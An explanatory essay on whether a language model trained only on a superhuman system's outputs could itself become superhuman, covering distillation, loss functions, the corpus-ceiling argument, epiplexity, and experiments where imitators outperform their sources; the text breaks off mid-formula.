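# Could a language model trained only on the outputs of a superhuman system become superhuman itself?

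## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all the models in wide use began by learning to predict text that people wrote, so people often call them imitators and argue that an imitator can be no better than what it imitates. The question here is what a model would learn if its text came instead from a system that outperforms every human at some task, such as a chess engine or a program that proves theorems no mathematician has proved. The model might acquire all of the system's ability, part of it, or little more than its style. The result depends a good deal on what the text contains and on what counts as success.

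### Learning to predict the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the models are trained. The network starts with random weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. The developers feed it a passage from the corpus, which is all the text or other records used to train the model. At each position, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A formula called the loss turns these probabilities into one number, which is low if the network gave a high probability to the token that came next. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next passage.

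*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates cross-entropy loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative logarithm of that probability. The cross-entropy loss is the average over all the tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token has a loss of one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, two bits if the probability was one quarter, and zero if the probability was one.

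This loss measures only how well a model predicts its corpus, not whether the contents are true or good. A model trained on chess games, for example, lowers it by predicting good and bad moves alike. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, nevertheless regards this process as the main source of the intelligence in current systems. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing what comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. One of those other techniques is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that pass some check. Because reinforcement learning can lead a model to discoveries that no corpus contains, the question excludes it from the imitator's training, although the superhuman system may well have learned that way.

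### Teachers, students and distillation

The teacher is the stronger system, and the student is the model trained on its outputs. Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or output probabilities.

The idea predates today's language models and began as a way to save computation. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to keep the accuracy of large ensembles (groups of models that pool their predictions) where storage or computing power was scarce, as in hearing aids. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana describe the method as running unlabelled examples through the large model, recording its scores, and training a small model on those scores alone. The small networks of 2006 often matched the ensembles they copied while using a thousandth of the parameters, or weights. Ba and Caruana point out that a student that copied its teacher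 perfectly would also make all of the teacher's mistakes.

The name came later, from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They were interested in the probabilities that a teacher gives to wrong answers. An image classifier looking at a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one still many times larger than it gives "carrot", and the ratio shows which things resemble which. To give these small probabilities more influence in training, Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a constant greater than one, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's flattened probabilities.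 Because it still had the correct labels, it does not count as a student that learned only from its teacher.

For language models the thing to copy is a distribution over next tokens. Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, write the student's loss at each position as a cross-entropy between the two models. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), then

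cross-entropy = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A closely related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

KL divergence = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

It is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

Suppose a teacher has a vocabulary of two tokens and, after "I really like", gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.75 and "tea" a probability of 0.25. A student that has learned nothing gives each token 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit on either token, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit. If the student learned to match the teacher exactly, its cross-entropy would fall to 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. It can't fall further because this is the teacher's own uncertainty. The KL divergence is the student's cross-entropy minus the teacher's uncertainty, which is about 0.19 bits before learning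 and zero after. Since the teacher's uncertainty is constant, training that lowers one measure lowers the other by the same amount.

Now suppose "chocolate" is the right answer, and a student gives it a probability of 0.99. This student answers better than its teacher, but its cross-entropy against the teacher is about 1.67 bits, worse than that of the student that had learned nothing. This is because the teacher writes "tea" one time in four, and the student's loss is nearly seven bits each time. The loss measures closeness to the teacher, so departing from the teacher raises it even when the departure is an improvement.

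### Three yardsticks

"Superhuman" means better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. For example, a chess program may be superhuman when it has a minute to search before each move, but not when it must move immediately. Searching means trying many continuations and comparing them before choosing a move.

Even when the task and conditions are settled, one can ask whether a student is better than the best humans, as good as its teacher, or better than it would have been with other training, such as training on human data. People who disagree about what imitation can achieve are sometimes just making different comparisons.

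A student model can improve by learning from a teacher and still perform worse than the teacher, as an experiment by Ba and Caruana shows. The task was to identify individual speech sounds in recordings of spoken English. A shallow network of about 12 million parameters, trained on the original labels, had an error rate of 23.1%. When Ba and Caruana trained a network of about the same size on the scores of a teacher, an ensemble of nine deeper networks, instead of the labels, the error rate fell to 21.6%. The teacher's error rate was 18.5%. A student fifteen times larger reached 20.0%. Ba and Caruana attributed the remaining gap to a lack of unlabelled recordings in the corpus for the teacher to score, so more data might have closed it.

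A student's score relative to its teacher also doesn't show whether the student is superhuman. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments with Atari video games in which the teachers had learned each game by trial and error, and the students were untrained networks that learned only from records of the teachers' play. In Breakout, where the teacher was superhuman, the student reached 94.7% of the teacher's score. In Q\*bert the student reached 155%, but the teacher played below human level, so even a student that beat it by a wide margin might not be superhuman. When a single student had to learn ten games together, it kept 32% of the teacher's score in Space Invaders, another game with a superhuman teacher. To say which of the students were superhuman, we would need human scores under the same rules.

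Chess makes such comparisons easier because it has a common scale. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, expresses playing strength as a number, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the players, with a win counting one point and a draw half a point. A player whose rating is d points lower than the opponent's can expect

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

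points per game. That comes to 36% for a gap of 100 points, 24% for 200 and 9% for 400. Imagine a teacher 600 points above the world champion and a student 200 points above the champion. The champion would score about 24% against the student, which is superhuman by any reasonable standard, while the student would score about 9% against its teacher. Most of the teacher's margin over humans would have been lost on the way, and a headline could truthfully report either result.

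Ratings can be compared only within the same pool of players. Ratings from an online chess site, the world federation and a list of engines are on different scales, so the difference between ratings from two of these sources doesn't reliably predict how the players would score against each other.

### What "only" leaves open

Several quite different experiments fit the description "trained only on the outputs of a superhuman system", and they need not have the same result.

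The records may hold more or less of what the teacher computed. At minimum, they hold a bare answer, such as a chess move or "yes". A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, adds the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Next-token probabilities add the alternatives that the teacher considered likely but did not write. Rusu and colleagues trained students of identical design on the same teachers' play, some on the teacher's best action alone and others on probabilities computed from the teacher's estimated value of every action. In Breakout, the students reached 77.6% of the teacher's score with best actions and 94.7% with probabilities. In Freeway, a simpler case, the scores were 101.4% and 103.5%. Training on bare moves can therefore lower the student's score considerably, though the effect varies from one game to the next. A long corpus of sampled text makes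 up for some of the missing probabilities, since a teacher that gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.75 will write it about three times in four. But this helps only where the same context recurs many times, which almost never happens in long texts.

The corpus may also be fixed, or the teacher may stay available during training. In the older of the two arrangements that Lin and colleagues contrast, the teacher writes a set of texts once and the student learns to predict them. The student then has no examples of how to continue after its own mistakes, because the teacher did not make them. In their alternative, now known as on-policy distillation, the student writes some of the training text itself, and the teacher supplies the next token, or the probabilities for it, at each step. This shows the student how to continue from text it wrote itself, which a fixed corpus cannot do. Both arrangements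 count as training "only" on the teacher's outputs, since every correction comes from the teacher.

The meaning of "only" also depends on the student's starting weights. If they are random, whatever the student can do after training came from the teacher's outputs, the design of the network and the training procedure. If the student has already learned from a large human corpus, "only" applies just to the last stage of training. A good result might then mean that the teacher passed on a new ability, or that its outputs brought out one the student already had.

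The inputs are a smaller source of information from outside the teacher. The speech recordings in Ba and Caruana's experiment came from human speakers, and the teacher only scored them. Rusu and colleagues came closer to training only on a teacher's outputs, since the game situations in their data also arose from the teacher's own play. For a language model, somebody has to choose the questions the teacher answers, and choosing them well is itself a contribution.

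Most experiments that bear on the question train the student on a fixed corpus, which Lin and colleagues in 2020 called the dominant technique for text generation. The experiments differ in their starting weights. Game-playing students usually start from random weights and learn from moves or from scores for moves. Students that learn from written reasoning usually start from a model already trained on human text. The strict version for language, in which the student starts from random weights and trains only on machine-written text, is rarer.

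### Two corpora that already exist

Superhuman training data already exists. The oldest large supply is games between chess engines, which have been stronger than any human player for about two decades. An engine can also evaluate any position, so the data can grow without limit and include a score for every legal move. Networks trained on such data play at about grandmaster strength without searching ahead.

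The other corpus is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with Claude, the company's model, and released it on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean rather than a paper in English. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and 17 million lines is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

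The proof was checked unusually thoroughly, and few human texts of its length have as strong a case for being correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and several separate proof checkers accepted the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a further check of all 175,187 files, which finished without an error.

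It is less clear whether the proof counts as the output of a superhuman system, because the result is beyond what any human had achieved but a human took part. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes choosing which two ideas to combine and guiding the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also builds on Mathlib, which people had been writing for years. It is best to call the proof a superhuman result from a partnership in which the machine did much of the work.

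As training data, it differs from the chess games in almost every respect. It is one fixed proof of one theorem, with no probabilities attached. It records every step of the finished argument but omits the failed attempts and the reasons for trying one idea before another. People have so far found it hard to learn from. Rubinstein's working guide, 265 pages written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on the Lean code for the central inequality instead of proving it in ordinary mathematical language. A student network could learn to predict those 17 million lines quite well and still be unable to find the next proof of that kind, because the file leaves out the search that produced them.

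## The argument that the training corpus sets a ceiling

The belief that an imitator can be no better than what it imitates rests on a short argument:

1. Training rewards a model for matching its corpus and for nothing else.
2. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would perform as the sources of the corpus do, and no better.
3. A model that matches its corpus imperfectly performs worse than the sources.
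4. So the corpus sets a ceiling on the model's performance.

The sources can be people or machines, so the argument applies to a superhuman corpus too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, covers both cases with the example of a model that has to learn when one search for information is enough and when to search again. Demonstrations by a person or a stronger model can bring the student up to the demonstrator's judgement, but according to the paper no number of them will take it further.

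In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the narrower, more cautious claim that imitating humans "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people understand, so human data can't contain them. An imitator may also inherit mistaken ways of thinking. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by testing their ideas against the world, which a pure imitator never does.

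Part of this objection doesn't apply if the text comes from a superhuman system, which may have proved the theorems or run the experiments itself. But Silver and Sutton also expect any static procedure for generating training data to fall behind an agent that keeps improving. A fixed corpus from a teacher that has stopped learning would have the same problem.

### What the mathematics supports

The first two premises follow from the loss. Recall that the cross-entropy is the source's own uncertainty, called its entropy, plus the KL divergence, and that training can change only the KL divergence. This is never negative. To see why, let p be the source's probabilities for the next token and q the model's. Then take the fact that ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, and put q(v)/p(v) in place of x:

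Σ p(v) ln [q(v) / p(v)] ≤ Σ p(v) [q(v)/p(v) − 1] = Σ q(v) − Σ p(v) = 1 − 1 = 0

The left-hand side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so the KL divergence is at least zero. Because ln x equals x − 1 only when x is 1, the divergence is zero only when q equals p for every token. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only if it matches the source exactly. Text sampled from such a model has the same distribution as the source's text, so any scoring method gives both the same average. The match holds in each context, so if the model is given the opening of a beginner's chess game, it continues like a beginner, even if the corpus also contains grandmasters' games.

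The third premise is false, because the student that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.99 matched its teacher poorly but gave better answers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources, including averaging out their errors.

A weaker statement, Pinsker's inequality, does hold. If the KL divergence between the teacher's whole answers and the student's is K bits, their success rates on any task differ by at most √(0.35 K), in either direction. K is the sum of the mismatches at every token, so the limit loosens as answers get longer. If the mismatch averages 0.001 bits per token, the success rates can differ by at most 19 percentage points over an answer of 100 tokens, but by up to 59 over 1,000 tokens. A student can therefore match its teacher closely at each token and still be much worse, or much better, on long tasks. These figures are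 upper limits, and the actual difference may be smaller because some of the mismatch may be in wording that doesn't affect success.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, rejected the ceiling argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that predicting text well requires a model to learn what produced it, including people's thoughts and ideas. He said that such a model, if asked what a person far more able than anyone alive would do, could extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". But no such person wrote any of the corpus, so the loss never rewarded a correct guess about one. The quality of such a guess depends on how the network generalises beyond its data.

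Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* (2023) that a model may need more ability to predict a text than the writer needed to produce it. For example, each line of a list might give the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The writer can pick 59 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,599, but a model reading from left to right sees 3,599 first and has to find the factors. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but much of the internet's encryption has long relied on the difficulty of factoring the product.

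Detective stories have the same structure. The novelist can choose the murderer before starting to write, while a model that predicts the name in the last chapter has to infer it from the clues.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the point to science in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later used his data to show that the planets move in ellipses. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model trained on texts written up to 1601 that has to predict each position of Mars that Brahe wrote down. Training would strengthen whatever in the network helped to forecast Mars, including on the nights when it seems to move backwards. The loss would keep falling as the forecasts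 improved, even after they were better than any Brahe could have made.

The example shows that the second premise is ambiguous. Brahe's journal has two sources, Brahe and Mars, and a perfect model of the journal would have to forecast Mars as well as the records allow. If "sources" means everything that shaped the text, the premise is true, but the human author's ability isn't the ceiling. If it means only the author, the premise is false for any text that records something the author couldn't have predicted.

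Several readers of Yudkowsky's post accepted the conclusion but not all of the reasoning. One commented that we can infer very little about what a system will learn from what its loss rewards. Nobody can predict lottery numbers, for example, even though people would profit from doing so. Another doubted that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could predict well enough for the argument to matter. A defender replied that the post was about the direction of training, and that a model at human level can still lower its loss by improving, so nothing in the objective stops it there. These positions are compatible. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat it as a separate question whether today's networks and training methods are enough, and they mention studies in which models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

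### Whether the ability shows in what the model writes

A model could be better than its sources at prediction and still write no better than they do. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a person well enough to foresee their mistakes, and who makes those mistakes when she plays them, although she isn't prone to them herself. Suppose a document states a theorem that nobody has proved, followed by the word "Proof". In a human corpus, the text after that word is nearly always a failed attempt, so a failed attempt is the best prediction, and predicting a correct proof would raise the model's loss. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* made the same point about dangerous abilities, arguing that text beyond anything the sources would write counts as a prediction error.

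The ability does show when the corpus records answers that its author didn't have to work out. A model that had learned to factor from the list of primes would write down the factors of a new product. A model trained on Brahe's journal would write down where Mars will be tomorrow. If asked to make up a new list or journal, the same models would write only what an ordinary person could.

What a model learns from a hard prediction problem can also help it with other tasks. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, using games from the chess site Lichess. They trained some networks on the moves of each game followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The first order is easier, because the network can get the final position by applying the moves one at a time. In the second, it has to infer what moves could have led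 to the position. Finzi and colleagues then trained the networks on 50,000 further examples of each of two new tasks. Both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the networks trained on the harder order were significantly better at judging which side had the better position and by how much. The games and players were the same in both corpora, so the difference came from what the networks had to infer. The networks needed the further training on the new task to show this difference.

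### Whether computing can add information

A more general version of the ceiling argument comes from information theory. Let W be something we want to know about, X some data on it, and Y anything computed from X. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can lose information about W but never add any. If a teacher learned everything it knows about the world from a human corpus, then its outputs contain no information about the world that the corpus lacked, and a student trained on them can't gain any either.

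AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is short too. By the standard measures, the trained program therefore contains almost no information beyond these rules and this algorithm, yet its network has tens of millions of weights and plays at a superhuman level.

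Finzi and colleagues trace the conflict to the classical measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could learn nothing from AlphaZero's games, because it could already play perfect chess by running a short program that tries every continuation to the end. A real student could never finish running that program, so the results of AlphaZero's computation are new to it.

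To measure what a limited observer can learn, they define a quantity called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. Each has a cost in bits: its own length, |P|, plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. Let P\* be the program with the lowest total cost. Then

epiplexity: S(X) = |P\*|

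time-bounded entropy: H(X) = the expected value of log [1 / P\*(X)]

The epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing power can find in the data, and the time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer. A long series of coin flips has one bit of entropy per flip and almost no epiplexity. The endless pattern 010101 has almost none of either. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that contains no more classical information than the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that the string looks almost entirely random to any observer with a realistic time limit, so the computation has added apparent randomness but almost no structure that the observer could learn.

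Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method measures the area between the loss curve and the final loss. They reason that if the loss falls far and for a long time, the network is absorbing a lot of structure. Their stricter method adds up the KL divergence between a teacher and a student throughout training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute to calculate, which limits their use as a direct training target.

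Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, all about equally short. The networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, and epiplexity was estimated for datasets of 100 million tokens. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly as Finzi and colleagues used more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Programs of almost the same length, run for the same number of steps, therefore produced datasets that differed greatly in how much the networks could learn from them.

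A second experiment compared the computation needed to generate data with the computation needed to predict it. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on a random row of 32 cells, which a network can learn to do, and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows, and a predictor that makes full use of the evidence still has h bits of uncertainty about the result. The networks reached this limit, so their loss settled at five bits when five cells were hidden. The computing power they needed grew exponentially with h, which is consistent with running every possible starting row forward and rejecting those that contradict the cells seen so far. The program that generated the data only had to run the rule forward from one complete starting row.

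The networks were no better than that program at producing rows, but they had learned to infer hidden causes, which the program could not do. The exponential growth in the number of possible starts is a serious limit, though. Hiding 30 cells instead of five would multiply that number by more than 30 million.

In a third experiment, inference took much less computation. Each text began with a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow each symbol, then gave a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the table. When part of the table was missing, the networks learned to use the rest and to estimate the missing entries from the sequence. Their final loss matched the theoretical best for a predictor that does both. Again, the program that generated the texts had no method for estimating missing entries.

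High epiplexity doesn't mean that what a network learns will be useful, since the measure counts structure of every kind. Computation also can't supply facts that don't follow from anything already known. In a comment on harsimony's *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022), the writer Gwern Branwen points out that a program with the rules of Go can generate new knowledge of the game by playing, but a model cannot work out the grammatical gender of a French noun it has never come across, however much it computes. The data processing inequality therefore limits what a model can learn about facts like noun gender. It has little bearing on chess or mathematics, where the hard part is working out what follows from the rules.

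### What a superhuman corpus changes

If the teacher is superhuman, human ability no longer limits the corpus, even on the strictest reading of the argument. By the second premise, a student that matched the teacher perfectly would have the same average performance, so it would be superhuman at the same task under the same conditions. But this holds only for a perfect match, and the premises don't show that a student will come close to one.

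A list of factored numbers shows how far a student can fall short of the ceiling. Suppose a superhuman system factors enormous numbers and publishes each one with its two prime factors. A student that matched this corpus would be superhuman at factoring. But an ordinary laptop can produce the same kind of list by choosing primes and multiplying them. If both choose their primes in the same way, the two corpora are statistically identical, and students will learn the same from either. They would probably pick up the layout and a few regularities, and perhaps learn to factor small numbers. Both corpora set the same ceiling, far above human level, and students get no closer to it when a superhuman system writes the list.

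Most superhuman corpora should be easier to learn from. Branwen notes that a single game of Go against a superhuman opponent provides about 80 valuable labels, since each of the opponent's moves shows what to play in one position. The student gets the result of a long search without carrying it out. How well it then plays in new positions depends on whether the results follow patterns it can learn, as under rule 54, or look random to it, as under rule 30. It also depends on the student's size and how many steps of computation it can take.

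Pinsker's inequality shows how closely matching the teacher would guarantee a superhuman student. Suppose the teacher solves 90% of a set of problems and the best humans solve 40%. The student is certain to beat the humans if its KL divergence from the teacher is below about 0.72 bits over a whole answer. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.0007 bits per token, an extremely close match. A student that misses this target may still do well, because it can phrase a solution differently without making it wrong. We therefore can't determine from the loss alone whether a student is superhuman, and have to measure its performance.

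The mathematical results of 2026 don't provide that measurement, because developers also train the leading models by reinforcement learning. The same is true of some older examples. Silver and Sutton report that DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs, which people had created over many years, and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, trained on human games of Go and went on to beat the best human players, but it also improved by playing against itself and searched ahead before each move. Its victories therefore don't show how far imitation alone would have taken it.

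## How an imitator can do better than its sources

An imitator can do better than its sources if it leaves out their mistakes. The simplest case is a corpus from many people who make different mistakes. Suppose a thousand chess players choose a move in the same position, which offers one right move and five wrong ones. Each player has a 50% chance of finding the right move and otherwise picks one of the wrong ones at random. The right move then makes up about 50% of the corpus and each wrong move about 10%. A model that learns these probabilities and samples its moves from them is right about half the time, as the players are, but if it always plays the most likely move, it is right every time.

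There are settings between these two. The temperature, which Hinton and colleagues raised above one to flatten a teacher's probabilities, can also go below one to sharpen a model's own. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In this position, its chance of playing the right move is

0.5^(1/T) / [0.5^(1/T) + 5 × 0.1^(1/T)]

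which comes to 50% at a temperature of 1, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.25.

Even if the players were much weaker and found the right move only 20% of the time, it would still be the most likely move in the corpus if their errors were spread evenly over five wrong moves, since each of those would appear only 16% of the time. This fails when the players share the same error. If 60% of them fall into a trap, a model that always plays the most likely move falls into it every time and does worse than the players do on average.

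*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. In the paper's terms, a model transcends its sources if it scores higher than the best of them. The proofs assume that all the sources answer the same questions equally often, and that the student has unlimited data and can learn any set of probabilities. At a temperature of one, such a student can't transcend its sources, because its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best. A sufficiently low temperature lets it transcend them if, and only if, always giving its most probable answer would score higher than the best source.

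Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition holds for a single expert who is right except for random mistakes, and for a group in which each expert is perfect in one area and guesses everywhere else. For example, a group might have ten experts, each covering a different tenth of the questions, with 20 possible answers to every question. On any question, one expert knows the answer and nine guess, so on average the right answer makes up 14.5% of the answers given and each wrong one 4.5%. Each expert alone is right 14.5% of the time, but a model trained on this data that always gives the most likely answer is always right.

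### Chess players who blunder in different places

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games from Lichess and trained three networks to predict the text of the games one character at a time. The first network learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300, and the third from players up to 1500. The ratings use Glicko-2, a relative of Elo, and the average player is around 1500. The networks had 50 million parameters each and were never given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues rated each network by having it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

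At a temperature of 0.001, which amounts to always choosing the likeliest character, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. (Elsewhere the paper puts the weaker one at about 1450.) They passed their caps only at low temperatures. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 would score about 7% against an opponent rated 1450, so the gain was large. Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to judge the moves of the network capped at 1000 at three temperatures:

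| Temperature | Engine's first choice | One of its top five | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move, and most of the gain came from a small share of positions. This fits the explanation, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different positions, the most popular move is seldom a blunder.

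The network capped at 1500 played at about the level of its data. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players disagree less. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. A player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, while players rated 1500 share the same gaps in knowledge.

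This evidence is indirect. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measurement leaves out much of the middle of the game. It also counts all disagreement, even between good moves. All three networks ended up near 1500, which could mean that a network of this size that isn't shown the board can't learn much more from human games. But the effect also appears in a network of a different design. In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) report that Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200, plays at about 1500.

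A rating of 1500 is ordinary for a human. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes three ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill denoising, the sources' errors cancel out. In skill selection, the model learns each subject from the people who know it. In skill generalization, it combines knowledge that no single person has in full. The experiments used about 54,500 invented facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, so that the networks could not have been trained on any of them before. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about what they believed.

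In the denoising experiment, each expert had a 20% chance of knowing any given fact and otherwise believed a false one of the same kind. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from the paragraphs of 100 such experts. When it gave its most likely answer, it completed more than 80% of the facts correctly, but when it sampled at a temperature of one, it was right only about as often as a single expert.

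Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, provided that those people write little about the subject. For example, a lawyer might be right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer the reverse. Each averages 60% over both subjects. If the lawyer writes 90% of the texts on law and the cryptographer writes 90% of those on cryptography, an exact imitator is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time in both subjects. It beats both experts' averages without lowering the temperature. The theorem in *Transcendence* rules this out only for experts who write equally often about everything. If each expert instead wrote 90% of the texts on the other's subject, the imitator would be right only 36% of the time.

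With two experts a and b, the taxonomy gives a condition that must hold for the imitator to beat both:

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected score on a question, g is the share of the texts on that question that the expert wrote, and E is the average over all questions. In the experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The network came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

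Generalization was much harder. The test questions joined two facts, such as who wrote a film and which award that writer received, and no expert knew both. A one-billion-parameter model from Meta learned nearly all the single facts, along with 80,000 joined facts, each within one expert's knowledge. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Varied phrasing raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly, because each step then used a fact that some expert had written about.

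According to the taxonomy, a network will learn to combine facts when that is simpler than memorising the combinations. Here, storing 54,500 single facts would have taken less space than storing 80,000 combined ones, but the network still failed on most new questions unless it wrote out the steps. So a student may be unable to answer a question even when its training corpus contains everything needed for the answer.

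*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five mechanisms, of which noise, specialization and interpolation match the three in the taxonomy. In its example of interpolation, one person knows the values of x + y + z and x − y + z, and another knows x + y + z and x + y − z. If the first person's values are 8 and 4 and the second's are 8 and 6, the first can work out that y is 2 and the second that z is 1, but neither can work out x − y − z. A model that learned from both would find that x is 5 and x − y − z is 2.

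Cunningham's other two mechanisms are priors (assumptions about which patterns are likely) and tacit knowledge. If a model's priors suit the subject better than those of its sources, it may find a pattern in their data that they missed, as in the example of Brahe's record of Mars. Cunningham adds that the wording of the prompt would then matter. The model would answer a question about where Venus will be on 16 June as the astronomers of its corpus would, but if the prompt were the opening of an observation log for that date, it might continue with the true position.

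Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their judgements but can't explain or apply in other ways. Many people can tell whether a slogan is persuasive but can't write a persuasive one. A model could learn to predict their verdicts by imitation, then outperform them by searching through thousands of slogans for the ones it scores highest.

Cunningham found no clear case of a language model beating people through better priors. He also notes that "superhuman" can mean anything from beating the average person to beating the best person on every question. A model can beat the best individual just by removing noise from people's answers and combining their specialties, but it needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to beat the best person on each question.

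### Learning from a single superhuman teacher

A corpus from one machine lacks the variety that most of these mechanisms need. Cunningham analyzes the single-source case in a simple linear model. If the source records everything it has observed and the student has the same priors, the student gives the same answers, including the mistakes. If the source records only part of what it has observed, the student does worse than the source on questions outside the corpus. If the source's answers contain random noise and the student sees enough of them, the student does better than the source.

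Random errors can cancel even when the student has only one teacher. But the teacher can usually remove them too, by lowering its sampling temperature or taking the most common answer from many attempts. A student that beats a teacher sampled at a temperature of one may only match the same teacher at a lower temperature, so a fair comparison uses the teacher's best setting.

Systematic errors don't cancel, and they can make up most of the total. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question and the deviation of the single answer. For the average of N answers, the expected squared error is

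μ² + A + B/N

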